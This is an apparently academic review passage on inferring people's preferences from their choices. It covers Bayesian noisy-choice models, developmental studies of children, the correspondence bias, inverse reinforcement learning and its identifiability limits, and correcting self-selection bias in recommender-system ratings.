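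Both parts of the Bayesian calculation mattered. One simplified model used only the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite. It ranked picking X over one alternative as stronger evidence than picking X over two, because a person who sometimes errs is more likely to choose their favourite when there are fewer alternatives. Its ranking correlated with the students' at −0.51. Another model used only how surprising the choice was, and its ranking correlated with the students' at 0.74. It went wrong on cards such as one with four bags that all contained X, where any particular choice is fairly surprising but none reveals anything about the person's preference for X.

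The other students saw the same cards, but with sets of electric shocks as the options, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. They ranked the cards quite differently. Someone who takes X and A instead of B may just want two sweets, but someone who accepts two shocks instead of one presumably finds both mild. The formula handles this with negative values alone, whereas a list of features would need new rules. The fit was slightly worse for shocks, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.93 for two versions of the full model, and the students also agreed less with one another.

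The students' rankings differed from the model's on some forced choices. Five cards showed a single option, and on eight others every option contained X. None of these 13 cards provides evidence about X's value, so the version of the model that estimates this value ranked them all equal. The students ranked the single-option cards below the rest. Jern and colleagues suggest that they did so because these cards obviously involved no choice.

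### Toys on a high shelf

The cards showed every option and made all of them equally easy to take. Outside a laboratory, observers often have to notice for themselves that something kept the person from an option. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (Pesowski, Denison and Friedman, 2016), children heard stories in which a character took the worse of two toys. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to say that the character preferred the worse toy after one such act than after a story in which the character took neither. From the age of five, children were less likely to infer this preference if a physical obstacle kept the character from the better toy.

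Results were more mixed for other kinds of obstacles. Five- and six-year-olds allowed for social and moral constraints, but had difficulty with limits on what the character knew. They were therefore prone to the same mistake as the shopping robot that took an unnoticed pack of peanuts for a rejected one. Adults allowed for ignorance, but their judgments did not change when the better toy belonged to somebody else. An observer who ignores ownership in this way will conclude that a person prefers the worse toy when that person is only respecting someone else's property.

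Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, found that children can come to overlook even a physical obstacle. In the study, 133 children aged 5 to 12 saw three girls in turn, each on her first day at a different school. Each girl's teacher told her that she had to pick a toy. One toy was on a low shelf and the other was on a shelf too high for her to reach, and she took the low one. The experimenter then asked the child whether the girl liked the toy she took more than the other one. An answer counted as correct only if the child did not say yes and gave the shelf as the reason. The share of children who answered correctly fell from 38 per cent for the first girl to 11 per cent for the third. The children almost always remembered which shelf the girl could reach, so they had not misunderstood the story. Children did much better on the third girl if they had first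 seen two girls who could reach both toys.

By the third girl, some children remarked that she could have asked the teacher for help. This was a reasonable point, because getting a toy from a high shelf takes effort, and not making that effort is weak evidence of not wanting the toy. But the shelf was no easier to reach for the third girl than for the first, so under Bayes' rule the children had no reason to change their answer. Amemiya and colleagues think that people stop seeing a constraint as a cause when it never varies. If so, the constraints people overlook most often will be permanent ones, such as those that come with poverty.

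In another version of the story there was only one toy on the shelf, and 27 per cent of answers were correct for both the first and the third girl. This result fits poorly with the prediction about Squirrel. The teacher had ruled out taking nothing, so the children had no reason to think that the girl preferred her toy to some unseen alternative, but few of them gave the correct answer. The experiment doesn't test the prediction directly, because it had no matching girl who was free to leave the toy alone, and some children may have had the right idea without being able to explain it.

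Stereotypes make older children more likely to infer a preference from a constrained choice. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* describes a study of 246 children aged 5 to 10, most of whom inferred a preference even when the choice was constrained. Nine- and ten-year-olds did so more often for stereotypical choices, such as a girl playing with a doll, than for neutral ones, while the youngest children did so about equally for both. A strong prior belief could produce the answers about stereotypical choices even if the children read the evidence correctly, because a child who already believes that girls like dolls will say so whether or not the girl had another toy. But it can't explain why so many children also inferred preferences from constrained choices that were neutral.

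### Essays written to order

The best-known experiments on forced behaviour concern opinions. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 American students an exam answer about Cuba under Fidel Castro, supposedly by a student at another university. They told some of the students that the instructor had let the writer choose a side, and others that the instructor had assigned it. All the students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Their own attitudes averaged 32 on the same scale.

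| Who picked the side? | Estimate after a pro-Castro essay | Estimate after an anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The difference in the bottom row, for assigned essays, was half as large as for essays whose writers had chosen their side. It would have been zero if readers had thought an assigned essay revealed nothing about its writer. Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had missed the instruction, so they repeated the experiment with speeches for a college debate and asked how free the speaker had been. Readers of assigned pro-Castro speeches rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, but the estimates still differed by almost 18 points. Having readers write an assigned speech themselves beforehand did not help. A third experiment, with tape-recorded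 speeches about racial segregation and a ready-made list of arguments for the speaker to use, gave the same general result.

Psychologists came to call this tendency the correspondence bias. The most famous explanation is Lee Ross's "fundamental attribution error" of 1977, the idea that people underrate the influence of situations and overrate that of character. Jones and Harris were more cautious, pointing out that the writers could have refused and that even those who complied had chosen which arguments to make. Jones and Harris would have expected people to infer nothing about the writers' views if the writers had only read out a prepared text under strong pressure.

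Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, develop this doubt into a defence of the readers. They argue that psychologists compared the readers with the wrong standard, one on which an instruction settles completely what a person will do. In their model, the probability that someone complies is

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d))),

where d is how far the person already leans towards the act and s is the push from the situation. This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with the pressure treated as a cost of refusing. As with the price of the pear, a stronger push makes the essay weaker evidence of what its writer thinks, but never quite worthless.

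Walker and colleagues assume that 88 per cent of neutral people would write an essay they were assigned, close to the 85 per cent that participants in an earlier study expected. When another psychologist told students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, about 67 per cent did so. Under Walker and colleagues' assumptions, a perfect Bayesian reader shows the same pattern as the students in the Castro experiment. Such a reader would ignore an assigned essay almost entirely only if compliance exceeded 98 per cent.

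Two further findings support this defence. In a 1982 experiment, readers who knew that a writer already favoured legalising marijuana still inferred that the experimenter had pushed for a favourable essay. We would not expect this if people always attributed too much to character, but it follows from the formula, in which s and d play the same role. In another study, readers of a weak essay defending an assigned position concluded that its writer held the opposite view. This inference is also reasonable if readers expect a writer who agrees with a position to argue for it better.

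The match is less impressive than it looks, however, because Walker and colleagues show that partial discounting appears under almost any plausible settings of their model. Finding it therefore doesn't establish whether the readers discounted by the right amount. Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that the same data could arise if readers made two errors, first believing that the instruction left no choice and then failing to draw the conclusion that follows. They reject this explanation as needlessly complicated. The low ratings of the speakers' freedom seem to merit more weight than that, although "very little choice" is not the same as none.

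Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, distinguishes whether judgements are consistent with a reader's own beliefs about the situation from whether they are right about the writer. The dispute tends to confuse the two. His Bayesian model suggests that readers' judgements are consistent. But when people read essays that real participants had written under instruction, their estimates were closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported. The most likely explanation is that readers reason acceptably but from a poor estimate of the pressure on the writer. The high-shelf experiment needs a different explanation, because the children's answers changed while the obstacle stayed the same.

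Jennings also works out when an assigned essay would be uninformative about the writer's beliefs. The instruction must be equally compelling whatever the writer believes, and the sides must have been assigned without regard to belief. If a debating captain assigns speakers the sides they agree with, their speeches are good evidence of their opinions, even if none of them would have dared to refuse.

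### Where human observers differ from the algorithms

Like the models that best fit human judgements, the algorithms combine the noisy-choice model with Bayes' rule. In a further experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants did not expect others to choose perfectly. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites the studies of Squirrel and the sweets as evidence that people can infer preferences, and gives its simulated learners a Boltzmann-rational model of the people they learn from.

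Human observers bring knowledge that the basic algorithms lack. If Lucas and colleagues are right about the box of discs, preschoolers consider an option that nobody showed them, whereas a noisy-choice learner is limited to the options on its list. People also have some idea of how hard it is to refuse an instructor or a debating captain, but an algorithm must get that estimate from its designer or from other data. However, people may get used to a constraint that recurs often, while an algorithm with the right list of options accounts for it every time.

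People also start from their own tastes. In a 1997 experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for some food. Only one in eight 14-month-olds handed over broccoli, compared with 69 per cent of 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger children's assumption that everyone shares the same preferences may be reasonable for someone who has seen few choices, because it is the simpler hypothesis until enough disagreements accumulate.

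Adults may also assume that others share their views when the evidence is ambiguous. In Jones and Harris's second experiment, seven students read an assigned pro-Castro speech without first writing one themselves, and the attitude they attributed to the speaker correlated 0.93 with their own. Eight others had to write a pro-Castro speech before reading one. Their correlation was −0.51, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few people. After arguing for something they did not believe, these students apparently no longer used their own opinion as a guide to the speaker's.

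## What can be learned by watching people who are not trying to teach

A human observer usually sees only a few of another person's choices and fills in the rest from experience. A computer lacks that experience but can record far more choices. Passive observation doesn't require anyone to set a task, answer questions or demonstrate anything.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used records of this kind. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function describes how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommending routes with it improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent. Journeys provide evidence of preferences that few travellers could state, such as how many minutes they would give up to avoid a hill.

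Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, note that any record of human behaviour is a potential source, from Facebook's logs, with their trillions of data points, to videos and history books. Most of these records are hard to use, because IRL requires data on both a person's situation and their actions. A website can log both, but a program given a video of two pilots has to infer that one of them has nudged a control. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the program also has to determine whether the blow was a choice. Logs also leave out most of a person's life. They will show a student's visits to a page of course notes but probably not the exam she was preparing for, so she may seem to be reading the notes for pleasure.

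### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a learner that knew exactly how someone behaves in every state could not work out their reward function from that alone. Ng and Russell's simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The noisy-choice model rules out this reward function, since it predicts that a driver who wanted nothing would turn at random at every junction. But Rawat and Rust point out that the learner can always set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β set to 1, this reward fits any behaviour perfectly, though it implies that someone who walks to the kitchen for coffee wants each step for its own sake.

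There is a whole family of reward functions that produce the same behaviour. Ng and two colleagues described it in 1999 under the name of potential-based reward shaping. Starting from any reward function r, the learner can construct another,

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where γ is the discount factor, h is any function that assigns a number to each state, and E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that action a may lead to. The extra terms work like a refundable deposit. On entering a state the person receives an amount that depends on h, and at the next step they pay it back. Over time everything cancels except −h(s) for the state in which they started, and that amount is the same whatever they do.

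Suppose a person can be in a house or a garden, and in each place can stay or walk to the other. They get a reward of 1 each time they choose to stay in the garden, and 0 for any other choice. Let γ be 0.9, and let h be 10 for the garden and 0 for the house.

| Place and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| House, stay | 0 | 0 |
| House, walk to the garden | 0 | 9 |
| Garden, stay | 1 | 0 |
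| Garden, walk to the house | 0 | −10 |

Under the original reward function, the person enjoys sitting in the garden. Under the shaped one, they get nothing out of sitting there, but love walking to the garden and hate walking back. Both reward functions give the same differences in value (Q*) between actions. In the house, walking is better than staying by 0.9, and in the garden, staying is better than walking by 1.9. The noisy-choice formula depends only on these differences, so each action is equally probable under either reward function, and watching the person for longer won't help tell the two apart.

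Scale causes a milder problem. Because β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, the learner can't tell a strong preference from careful choice. This ambiguity doesn't affect the order in which someone ranks outcomes, or ratios such as how many minutes of driving they would accept to avoid a hill.

Rawat and Rust describe several ways to narrow down the possibilities, all of which need information from outside the record. One is to fix the reward for one action in every state, which they call an anchor. In the example, a learner could reject the shaped rewards if it were told that staying in the house and walking back to it were both worth 0. Lee, Sudhir and Wang used this kind of anchor to study people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can always stop, so the researchers set the reward for stopping at 0, with no rewards afterwards, which let them work out the reward for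 reading on. If the anchor is wrong, the model will still fit the record perfectly but may make wrong predictions elsewhere.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends on a few known features, as in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study. A third is to observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which determines the rewards up to a constant. A learner that only watches has to wait for the environment to change, whereas one that can choose the situation could arrange the change itself. Even then, the learner usually has to assume the discount factor and that people know the consequences of their actions.

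### Predicting behaviour after a change

Suppose someone locks the garden gate, so that anyone who sets out from the house ends up back in it. Setting out is now worth the same as staying under the original reward function, but the shaped one still gives 9 for every attempt. A learner using the shaped function would therefore predict that the person will keep walking to the locked gate.

This error did no harm before the gate was locked, because both reward functions gave the same predictions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) makes the same point about transport. A reward function that reproduces today's journeys may not predict how drivers will respond to a toll or a road closure. Testing it on journeys held back from training doesn't show whether it can, because those journeys come from the same people on the same roads. Tran and colleagues find limited evidence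 that the models can predict the effects of actual interventions or transfer to another road network. Predicting the effects of a closure also requires a model of congestion, because drivers who avoid the closed road will slow traffic on others.

The Google Maps result is therefore strong evidence about recommending routes on existing roads, but weaker evidence about what travellers want. Rawat and Rust warn of a similar problem with self-driving cars. If a car's designers learn a reward function from city traffic without separating what drivers want from how the traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside.

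In an experiment by Fu and colleagues that Rawat and Rust describe, two programs learned to control a simulated four-legged ant. One learned to match the recorded movements. The other included a separate term for h so that the reward function it learned would carry over to new conditions. When the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs, the first program failed completely, but the ant used the second program's reward function to learn a new crawling gait. However, the mathematical guarantee behind the second method holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards depend only on the state. The second condition seldom holds for people, who usually care how they get somewhere as well as where they end up.

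Preferences inferred from people's behaviour can sometimes predict what they will do when conditions change. In field experiments that Rawat and Rust cite, economists estimated preferences from the control group alone and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. These tests deserve more weight than a good fit to familiar behaviour, because a model can fit that behaviour well and still be badly wrong about someone's goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will be right 99 per cent of the time. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the work leads to it might predict less accurately.

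### Preferences and irrationality

So far the learner has known how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The learner has to work out both the reward function and the planner from the person's behaviour alone.

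Someone who always takes apples rather than pears may like apples and choose well, hate apples and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and take apples regardless. All three explanations fit the observed choices, but a robot should bring apples in the first case and pears in the second, and need not bring either in the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every possible policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the observed policy. More data can't help, since they already assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy. Watching the person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping, but it won't necessarily reduce this one. A robot could therefore do very badly, since whatever it does, some reward function will make its loss, compared with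 the best it could have done, at least half of the largest loss possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out an explanation. Running the planner on the reward function yields the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines turn that program into an explanation in which the person wants to do whatever they do at each moment, or wants nothing and just follows the policy. These empty explanations are therefore among the shortest. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner's response to it also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

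They also argue that any sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones, because it must specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also don't agree on what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked about a famous puzzle over gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, and even the theorem depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

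Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that nobody consistently chooses what they hate, but they point out that behaviour alone can't establish this. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be enough to infer preferences. The noisy-choice model already includes one, because a positive β excludes people who tend to choose the options they like less. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are behaviour too. The learner would have to assume that the answers are informative, and even the order of the questions can change them.

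A learner that already knows someone's goal can infer their mistakes instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists assumed that professional tennis players serve to win the game. The economists could then infer what the players believed about their chances with each type of serve, and they argued that distorted beliefs explain the players' poor choices. The method works because hardly anyone doubts that tennis professionals want to win.

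Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume less about how people go wrong. Their method needs only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. It keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit, so adding people can narrow this set but never widen it. A new person is sure to narrow it if their limit is low enough and they spend enough time on actions nobody else has taken. If the recorded behaviour is varied enough, the method can approach the set of reward functions under which the ideal behaviour would be best, even if nobody observed comes close to that behaviour.

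This works only if the limits are correct. If a person does worse than their stated limit, the method may discard the true reward function. Observing more people can never exclude a reward function that gives everything the same score, because nobody can fall short under it. Kim and colleagues also fix the scale by requiring all rewards to add up to 1, because "falling short by 0.1" would otherwise have no definite meaning.

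### Temptation and false beliefs

People sometimes give in to temptation or act on false beliefs, so their choices don't always reveal their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built both possibilities into a Bayesian learner. Their model of temptation divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. If both payments are 30 days further off, the larger one is worth slightly more (3.4 against 3.2). A person with these values will plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when the day comes.

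Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee that temptation will change their minds from people who don't. In their example, a walker looking for lunch takes the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, passes a branch of the Donut Store on the way, and goes in, even though another branch was closer to where they started. This makes sense if the walker preferred the cafe and didn't expect the smell of doughnuts to change their mind. Another walker takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the Donut Store, perhaps because they know they would be tempted. But if that route also passes the Noodle Shop, which is closed, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The learner considers these explanations together and gives each a probability.

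In a further test, the learner was given three trips by the same person, two ending at the Donut Store and one at the cafe. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A learner without a model of temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the cafe trip as noise.

When Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is consistent with an even split, but it does suggest that many people don't simply count visits. In another experiment, 120 people had evidence that the walker liked the cafe and knew which restaurants were open. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. People without this evidence more often suggested that the walker had false beliefs or liked a particular branch.

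These experiments show at most that the learner and the human judges make similar assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect. They can't show that the learner found the right answer, because the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences to discover. But a learner's assumptions can have a large effect on what it infers. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who had nine days to finish a tedious task and put it off until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a learner that allowed only for random errors was very confident that the person did not care about finishing. When the person finally did the task, the learner attributed the whole record to random errors and returned to roughly its original estimate. A learner that also allowed for impatience never became confident that the person did not care.

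Similar errors can affect what a website shows people next. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl, believing the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of a user's scrolling. If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one. System 2 can decide whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

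Let v be the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q, while system 1 carries on with probability p. If the user visits at all, the expected length of the session and its expected benefit to system 2 are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

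In each formula, the first term covers the items system 2 wanted and the second covers those viewed after it wanted to stop. Suppose each wanted item is worth 1 more than the alternative, and each unwanted one wastes time worth 1. A session of ten wanted items then has a benefit of 10, while an equally long session of six wanted and four unwanted items has a benefit of 2. The platform can't tell the two sessions apart by watching the user's behaviour during them.

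If the platform makes the second feed more compulsive without making it more valuable, sessions will grow until the user views as many unwanted items as wanted ones. Sessions are then at their longest, and the user gets no net benefit from them. If the feed becomes any more compulsive, the user will stop visiting altogether, after a long period in which every measurement seemed to be improving. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can benefit the user up to a point if the items that appeal to system 1 are also more valuable to system 2.

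In this model, users know how much a visit will be worth to them on average, so an occasional visit is evidence that they expect to benefit. It would not be evidence if users, like the walker who ended up eating doughnuts, could not foresee temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption by treating system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. This is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who plans to work all weekend and is glad to have been distracted.

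### People who are still learning

IRL normally assumes that people have finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from people who are still learning. For example, a film service may make recommendations to someone who is still discovering which films they enjoy.

They consider two kinds of people. The first is "no-regret", meaning that the average reward they lose per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can do almost as well as such a person by guessing that their last choice is the best option. But no method is guaranteed to discover how much better the best option is than the others. For example, if someone settles on apples and never eats anything else, an observer can't tell whether they find pears nearly as good or disgusting.

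The second kind of person keeps making noisy choices even after learning how rewarding each option is. An observer can estimate this person's rewards from how often they choose each option. If they end up taking apples 70 per cent of the time, pears 20 per cent and plums 10 per cent, then apples are worth about 1.25 more than pears, and pears about 0.7 more than plums, in units of β times value. The observer can measure these gaps because the person sometimes makes a worse choice. To turn the gaps into rewards, the observer has to know β and fix the total of all the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that some method can also match this kind of person's choice probabilities at a particular rate.

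Watching someone learn can reveal their preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, by Giles and Chan (2020), includes an example with two actions, A and B. A usually produces an apple and B a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. The less reliable the actions, the less an experienced person's choices reveal, because it matters less which action they take. If each action produces either fruit half the time, their choices reveal nothing. A beginner's first choice reveals nothing either, but afterwards they will tend to repeat an action that gave them the fruit they like and abandon one that didn't. An observer who sees which fruit came out can infer the beginner's taste from whether they repeat the action or switch, even when both actions work equally well and the beginner wrongly concludes that one is better.

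Giles and Chan also simulated an environment with four shaped reward functions, which produce identical behaviour in an experienced person. Watching the experienced person provided no evidence about which reward function was correct. With β at 5, the observer became practically certain after watching a beginner for 500 runs. The beginner started by valuing every action at zero, and adjusted that value only for actions they tried, according to the total reward that followed. Shaping raises or lowers the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. That makes no difference to someone who knows all the values, but it affects how a beginner compares the actions they have tried with those they haven't.

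The advantage depends on knowing that the person is learning. In a test on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer that mistook a learning person for an experienced one gave the correct reward function a probability only slightly above the 4 per cent expected from guessing, even after 181 runs. Being wrong only about how the person learned usually did much less damage. Researchers who collect demonstrations can avoid the problem by letting people practise first. With passive records, the observer has to work out who is a beginner, and it may misjudge what beginners expected at the start. Giles and Chan's simulated beginners expected nothing from any option, which is seldom true of people.

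### What people leave behind

A learner may be able to infer something about people from the state in which they left a room, even if it has never seen them act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Its owner has forgotten to tell it not to break the vase. But people have been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so they have probably been taking care not to break it.

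The calculation uses the noisy-choice model, but adds up the probabilities of every history that could have led to the present state:

P(state | r) = Σ P(history | r),

where the sum runs over all the histories that end in that state. Suppose someone has crossed the room ten times, and a person who didn't care about the vase would have broken it on one crossing in five. The chance that it would have survived their carelessness is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Finding it intact therefore favours the hypothesis that they were careful by about 9 to 1. A carpet that looks the same however often people walk on it provides no such evidence.

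In simulations, the method also inferred things people wanted done. A robot with no instructions found two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that the owner wanted apples picked, and picked more. In another test, a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred both that the owner wanted the train to run and that they disliked having batteries around, because the two preferences would have left almost the same evidence. The mistake did no harm, since either preference would lead the robot to put the second battery in the train.

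Shah and colleagues gave the robot a list of relevant features and complete knowledge of how the environment works. Without that knowledge, it could not tell whether the apples had fallen into the basket or somebody had put them there. The robot also needs a reasonable idea of how long people have been in the environment. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery. If the robot assumes that the owner has been there for 100 steps, the only explanation for a running train and one missing battery is that the owner waited until the 98th step to put the battery in. Hardly any reward function would explain that wait, so the robot performs worse.

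An intact vase is evidence of care only if people could easily have broken it. In one simulated room, the vase stood far from any sensible route to the owner's goal, so it would have survived whether or not the owner cared about it. The robot inferred almost no preference about the vase and broke it on the way to its own goal.

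## Self-selected records and hidden causes of choice

The vase in the far corner was uninformative because nobody had a reason to go near it. Records of people's choices have gaps for a similar reason. People mostly play songs, watch films and ask questions that already interest them, so the record contains little about anything else. This is called self-selection, because people's own preferences influence which of their choices are recorded. It can mislead a learner even if every recorded choice was free and sincere.

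Suppose a music service has 100 songs. A user would give half of them 5 stars and the other half 1 star, so their average opinion is 3. They rate each good song with probability 0.8 and each bad one with probability 0.2. The record will then contain about 40 fives and 10 ones, with a mean of about 4.2. This mean correctly measures how much the user likes the songs they rate, but using it to estimate their opinion of the whole catalogue would give a figure about 1.2 stars too high.

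### Weighting the ratings

If the learner knows the probability p that each rating enters the record, it can undo the distortion by dividing each rating by its p:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ rating / p,

where N is the number of songs and the sum runs over the recorded ratings. Each five now counts as 1.25 songs and each one counts as 5 songs, so the estimate is (250 + 50)/100, or 3. This works because a song with recording probability p contributes its rating divided by p, but only a fraction p of the time. On average, it contributes exactly its rating. Survey statisticians have long used this inverse weighting, and Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommender systems.

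The method fails if some ratings have no chance of being in the record. If the user never rates bad songs, there is nothing to weight, and the record looks the same whether those songs deserve 1 star or 3. Very small probabilities cause almost as much trouble. Suppose the user rates bad songs with probability 0.01. About 60 per cent of the time the record will contain no bad songs, and the estimate will be about 2.5. Otherwise it will usually contain one, which counts as 100 songs and raises the estimate to 3.5. The estimates average 3 over many such records, but hardly any of them are close to 3. Schnabel and colleagues show that overstating the smallest probabilities can be worthwhile, because it makes the estimates steadier while adding only a little bias.

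The probabilities may also be wrong. A learner that used 0.6 and 0.4 instead would estimate 3.6, which is still closer to the truth than 4.2. Schnabel and colleagues found that estimated probabilities don't have to be exact to be useful, as long as they are better than assuming that every rating is equally likely to be recorded.

But the record alone can't supply even rough probabilities. Forty fives and ten ones are just what we would expect from this user, and also from someone who likes 80 of the 100 songs and rates half of them at random. To tell these users apart, the learner needs to know how common each rating would be if people rated everything. A small random sample can provide this. The learner can then use Bayes' rule:

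P(recorded | rating) = P(rating | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(rating).

In the example, fives make up 0.8 of the recorded ratings, the user rates half of all songs, and half of the songs in a random sample would get a five. The recording probability for a five is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8.

### Songs people chose and songs they were given

In 2006, researchers collected such a sample from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012, *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*). Each participant listened to clips of ten songs, drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and rated them from 1 to 5 stars. Marlin and colleagues compared these ratings with the ones that 5,400 of the participants had already given to songs on the list while using the service. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the randomly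 chosen songs. When someone had rated the same song both times, the two ratings generally agreed well, so the difference did not arise simply because participants had become harsher.

From a subgroup of 400 participants, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a rating was to be in the service's record.

| Rating the user would give | Probability that the record contains it |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.014 |
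| 2 stars | 0.011 |
| 3 stars | 0.027 |
| 4 stars | 0.063 |
| 5 stars | 0.225 |

A rating of five was about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a rating of one. Yet when asked about their habits, 78 per cent of users said they very often rated songs they hated, compared with 94 per cent for songs they loved and 37 per cent for songs they felt neutral about. Both findings can hold if users seldom heard songs they hated, which is likely, since their ratings influenced what their station played. Ratings would then be missing partly because of what users chose to rate and partly because of what the service played.

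Marlin and colleagues next trained two models on about 218,000 self-selected ratings and had them predict ratings of the random songs. The model that ignored self-selection was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. The other, which included the probabilities in the table, was wrong by 0.71. When the second model had to learn the probabilities itself, its predictions were much worse, even when it started from the table's values. It tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as two stars.

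Developers who test a model only on more self-selected ratings won't notice the problem because, as Marlin (2009) points out in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, the biases in the training and test data cancel out. The LaunchCast sample was also affected by selection, since participants volunteered by clicking a link and every song on the list already had at least 500 ratings. The sample is still much better evidence about the other songs than the service's own record.

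Schnabel and colleagues show how badly self-selection can distort a comparison between two models. They filled in every entry of a table of film ratings, then made two flawed sets of predictions. One set gave 5 stars to some films that deserved 1, and the other did so for the same number of films that deserved 4. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the errors calculated from the 5 per cent of ratings that simulated users revealed were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. With inverse weighting, the average estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

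They also used inverse weighting to train a model on the LaunchCast ratings. Its mean squared error on random songs was 0.99, compared with 1.89 for the same kind of model without weighting. They estimated the recording probabilities using 5 per cent of the random ratings.

In a second experiment, 290 online workers browsed a simulated shop for the coat they most wanted to buy, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time Schnabel and colleagues estimated the probabilities from characteristics such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, instead of using a random sample. Weighting reduced the error only from 1.20 to 1.09. The shoppers' browsing may have been less selective than the radio users' listening, or the characteristics may not have captured why people looked at a coat.

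Later researchers have kept the weighting formula and focused on the probabilities. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) warns that the method is guaranteed to work only if the probabilities are properly specified, and says that how to obtain them is an open question. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) addresses records in which several factors affect what people rate. A single probability for each star rating can't represent all of these factors.

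### Hidden common causes

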